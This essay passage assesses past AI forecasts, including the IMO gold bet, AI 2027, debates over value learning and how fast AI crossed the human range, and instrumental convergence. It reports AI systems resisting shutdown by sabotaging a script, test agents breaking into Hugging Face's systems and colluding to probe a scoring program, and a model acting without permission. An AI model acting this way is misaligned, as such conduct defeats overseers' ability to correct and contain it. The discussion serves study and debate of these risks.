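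In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each scored 35 points out of 42, the threshold for gold. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, a blog post from that month, notes that prediction markets had given this a low probability. The president of the olympiad confirmed Google's score, while OpenAI relied on three former medallists to grade its solutions. According to a comment on Christiano's post, he confirmed that he had lost.

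The table compares the forecasts, treating the two men's bounds as exact figures. The last column shows how many coin tosses in a row would have to land heads to be equally surprising.

| Forecaster | Chance given to gold by 2025 | Surprise at the result, in coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 2.6 |
| Specialists in the 2022 tournament | 8.6% | 3.5 |
| Christiano | 8% | 3.6 |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 2.3% | 5.4 |

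Yudkowsky won, but he too had thought a gold medal unlikely. A public prediction market that opened when Christiano published the bet did better than all of them. It stood at 58% before one trader, who thought that was too high, pushed it down to 40%. Alexander Wei, who went on to lead OpenAI's olympiad work, also underestimated progress. He recalled predicting in 2021 that AI would score 30% on a much easier set of mathematics problems by July 2025, and thinking that everyone else was too optimistic.

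The mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing such results too closely with those of students. He pointed out that a team's score would rise a great deal if its leader could give the students days for each problem, submit only the best of six attempts, or quietly withdraw when they failed. Google had given its system general hints and a collection of good solutions to earlier problems. Such differences matter when comparing AI systems with one another, but they matter less for the bet, because most school students would score close to zero even with that kind of help. Neither system solved the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest. Christiano had put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem even lower, at 4%.

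If this one bit were the only evidence, someone who had trusted the two men equally would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Christiano first wrote that readers should make this update, but withdrew the advice when a commenter objected that neither man had spent more than a few hours on the question. Yudkowsky's success is evidence that he was right to expect surprises, but it is a single result, and both men were guessing about a field neither had worked in.

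### *AI 2027*

In April 2025 a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes month by month how AI might automate AI research and soon become far more capable than people. It is mostly a story, but it includes many dates and quantities that readers can compare with events. The group graded the first part of its own scenario and found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. In a later update the figure was nearer 75%.

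In the scenario, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, that would take about 35 months, until March 2028, and at 75% it would take about 31 months, until late 2027. Both calculations assume a constant pace, whereas the scenario depends on progress speeding up as AI takes over research.

Whether 65% is a good result depends on what a rival would have predicted. A sceptic who expected half the scenario's pace would have been off by 15 points at 65%, compared with 35 for the scenario. At 75%, both would have been off by 25 points. Someone who expected almost no progress would have done far worse than either. These comparisons are hypothetical because nobody published a rival scenario detailed enough to score in the same way.

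The forecasters graded their own work, as Kurzweil did through the reviews he commissioned, but their conclusion was unfavorable to them: they had predicted faster progress than occurred. They have graded only the part of the scenario that covers ordinary progress by human researchers with some help from AI, not the later part that made it famous, in which AI improves itself so quickly that people lose control.

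### Whether AI's grasp of human values refutes the warnings

Other predictions were not numerical, and people still disagree about whether they came true. Yudkowsky and his colleagues warned for years that human values are complex, and that leaving out even one of them could be disastrous. In one of their examples, an AI has almost all human values but lacks a dislike of boredom, so it fills the future with one perfect experience, repeated forever. They used this complexity to argue that friendly AI would be hard to build.

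Language models now answer everyday moral questions about as well as an ordinary person. Critics say this refutes an important part of the warning. An AI might fail to do what people want because people can't specify what they want, or because the AI understands what they want and does something else. The critics argue that the institute expected both problems to be hard and that the first turned out to be easy, since people can now describe a plan to a model and ask whether the result would be good or bad.

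The institute's defenders reply that they always expected a very capable AI to understand human values, and that the hard part was making it care about them. They add that everyday questions are too easy a test. An AI redesigning the world would face choices that nobody has faced, and a model's answers to those might be worthless. If a more powerful AI searched for the plan the model rated highest, it might find a bizarre one that the model approved by mistake. The critics answer that no person can describe the ideal future in detail either, and that an AI with ordinary moral sense would know not to do anything drastic and irreversible without asking.

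Both sides can find support in the old essays, because nobody specified how accurate an AI's judgement would have to be, in which situations, or by when. One claim was that people would be unable to write down human values as explicit rules. They still can't, but they got around the problem by training models on enormous amounts of human writing. Another claim was that it would be very hard to build anything that could tell good outcomes from bad ones as reliably as a person. This looks wrong for familiar situations, and anyone who made the claim should now think friendly AI is somewhat easier to build than they did before.

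The remaining claim is that an AI might know what people want and not do it. Asking a model moral questions doesn't test this. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it tended to go ahead without permission, and a model can do that even if it can explain why it should ask first.

### Whether AI crossed the human range quickly

Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others also argued that an AI that reached the level of a very dull person should pass Einstein very soon afterwards. They reasoned that the two people's brains have almost the same design, and that the difference between them looks large only to humans.

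In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 dialogue between the AI researchers Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Demski put the writing of OpenAI's GPT-1 (June 2018) at the level of an elementary-school pupil. He placed GPT-3 (June 2020) at high-school level and Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) at the level of a graduate student in every subject at once. He acknowledged that the comparison is loose. GPT-4, for example, did very well on a university entrance test in mathematics but still made basic mistakes in arithmetic.

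On this record, AI took nearly six years to get from the bottom of the range to near the top. If "quickly" means quickly compared with earlier progress, the argument did well, because the field had taken 62 years, from 1956 to 2018, to reach the bottom. But if it means too quickly for people to react, as a forecast of sudden takeover requires, the argument failed, because companies released a series of models over those six years, and governments and researchers had time to study them. The original argument gave no number of years, so we can't tell from it which reading is fair.

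*≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, a LessWrong post from early 2025, argues that the prediction was wrong because intelligence is not a single quantity. It distinguishes producing thoughts from assessing them. It says language models went from below to above human level at producing thoughts within a few years, but improved much more slowly at long chains of reasoning, where one bad step ruins the rest. Its example is a puzzle about seven cards in a circle, which GPT-4 answered wrongly in April 2023 without working through it. Later models wrote out their steps, and the newest ones checked their answers and tried again.

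This explains why models could be brilliant and foolish in the same conversation. But the post also estimated that the best models of early 2025 could manage about four dependent steps, and suggested that AI able to do difficult research was perhaps fifteen years away. The four-step estimate was presented as a guess, and it soon looked too low. Within months, the olympiad systems were writing proofs several pages long. Wei described the progress by how long the best people need to solve a problem, which had risen from about 6 seconds on an early benchmark to about 100 minutes at the olympiad.

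Demski also extrapolated from his record, arguing that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right at the human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that it might not be a coincidence, because models learn mostly from text that people wrote. Demski accepted this as an objection to the simple version of his argument, but said developers had since begun training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, which removes that constraint for some subjects. Benson-Tilsen still wanted to know what justified extending the trend from familiar tasks to original ones. According to Benson-Tilsen, Demski gives about a 50% chance that AI will be improving itself rapidly and without limit by 2029, a forecast that people will be able to score.

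### Whether recent incidents confirm instrumental convergence

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, gave models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down partway through. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown script so that it could carry on. This looks like what instrumental convergence predicts, since a model that is switched off can't finish its work. But when researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the test with one of their own models, the behaviour disappeared once the instructions clearly gave priority to allowing the shutdown. The model had apparently treated the shutdown as an obstacle to its task, which is a simpler explanation than a general tendency to protect itself. It is still worrying that the model had to be told to let people switch it off.

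The incident at Hugging Face was far more serious because it happened outside a laboratory. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

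People who believe in instrumental convergence can point out that nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. The agents' task was to do well in a test, and they gathered information, access and allies because these helped them do it. This fits Omohundro's 2008 prediction, and the incident should surprise him less than it surprises a reader who expected AI to behave like a route planner.

The simpler explanation is that OpenAI had trained the agents to get high scores, then given them a test that awarded points for breaking into computers. The agents kept breaking into computers outside the test. Developers had long known that AI systems exploit the way people score them, as the boat-racing system did. On this account, the incident is evidence about the effects of one kind of training, but provides little evidence about what agents with other goals would do.

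That difference matters because instrumental convergence is a claim about agents with very different goals. The agents in the incident had much the same goal and were in the same kind of test, so the 700 attackers are much closer to one piece of evidence than to 700. A better test would give agents unrelated work, such as booking travel or editing a report, and check whether they also try to gain access they don't need or avoid being switched off.

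Armstrong and colleagues had already divided Omohundro's thesis into a weak version, that an AI *could* develop such drives although nobody programmed them, and a strong version, that an AI very probably would. They considered the weak version almost certainly true but thought the strong one needed further assumptions, since many people, who are also intelligent agents with goals, turn down powerful careers and make no effort to become more rational. The recent incidents support the weak version. To support the strong one, researchers would need to know how often agents had the opportunity to behave this way and didn't, and such cases rarely make the news.

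### The record by type of claim

| Type of claim | What happened | How good the test was |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival: what machines will or won't be able to do | The Dartmouth organisers were right that machines could learn to use language. Dreyfus was right about the obstacles and wrong about the limit | Fair in hindsight, but nobody had agreed on a deadline |
| Date: when they will do it | Good's date passed without an ultraintelligent machine, and the 95 predicted dates were scattered over decades. For olympiad gold, most forecasters erred in the other direction | Good for the olympiad, which had a deadline, a rival and a score |
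| Speed: how fast progress will be | *AI 2027* ran at 65% to 75% of its predicted pace. AI took about six years to cross much of the human range | Partial, because no rival scenario exists and the fastest stages have not come due |
| Behaviour: what AI will do | AI learned to judge everyday outcomes more easily than some had warned. Agents sought access that nobody had given them | Weak, because people chose the interpretation afterwards |

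Forecasters of the 1950s and 1960s mostly expected advances too early, while those of the early 2020s mostly expected them too late, so correcting for the first error would have made the second worse. The table also contains no clear case of a long verbal argument that correctly predicted the date, the speed and the behaviour together.

Predictions about brain emulation have hardly any track record. Armstrong and colleagues thought the 2008 roadmap for the field was unusually easy to test, because it says what engineers have to achieve at each stage. They distinguish goals that need only hard work and money from goals that need an insight, such as proving a famous mathematical conjecture. They found convincing the argument that emulation is the first kind, which is much easier to predict. So far the evidence is partial, since researchers have mapped a fly's brain but not emulated it. Eon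 Systems' plan to emulate a mouse by about March 2028 is one of the few claims that can be checked soon.

Nobody can check Hanson's social forecasts until cheap emulations exist. But Armstrong and colleagues examined his inference from earlier jumps in economic growth, asking whether the pattern would have held if history had gone slightly differently. Farming might have begun much later in a different climate, and industry might have come later if Europe had had less coal. The intervals between the jumps therefore seem to depend partly on accidents, which makes them a poor guide to the next one. Moore's law passes this test more easily, because it is hard to think of a small change to the last fifty years that would have stopped computers from improving.

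### From near-term success to superhuman AI

A good record on near-term questions would still be weak evidence about what happens when AI is far more capable than people. A correct prediction supports one view over another only to the extent that the result was less likely under the other view. If a pessimist gave some result an 80% chance and an optimist gave it 70%, its occurrence shifts the odds towards the pessimist by a factor of only 1.14. Even ten such results, if they were independent, would shift the odds by less than a factor of four. Near-term results about AI are seldom independent, since one unexpected advance in training can determine several at once.

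The Forecasting Research Institute found no clear relationship between how accurate people had been on its near-term questions and how likely they thought a catastrophe was in the long run. Readers therefore can't settle the dispute about long-run catastrophe by trusting whoever did best on the near-term questions.

Before the olympiad, Christiano had said that if he lost, he expected to raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to about 50%. But he also wrote that the result would be little evidence about deep questions about intelligence, or about whether progress is smooth in fields where many people are competing, because few people had been working on automated proofs. He would have preferred to bet on something more relevant to those questions. He and Yudkowsky had also looked for an outcome that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that Yudkowsky would also risk being badly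 wrong, but they couldn't find a clear disagreement of that kind that would be resolved in time.
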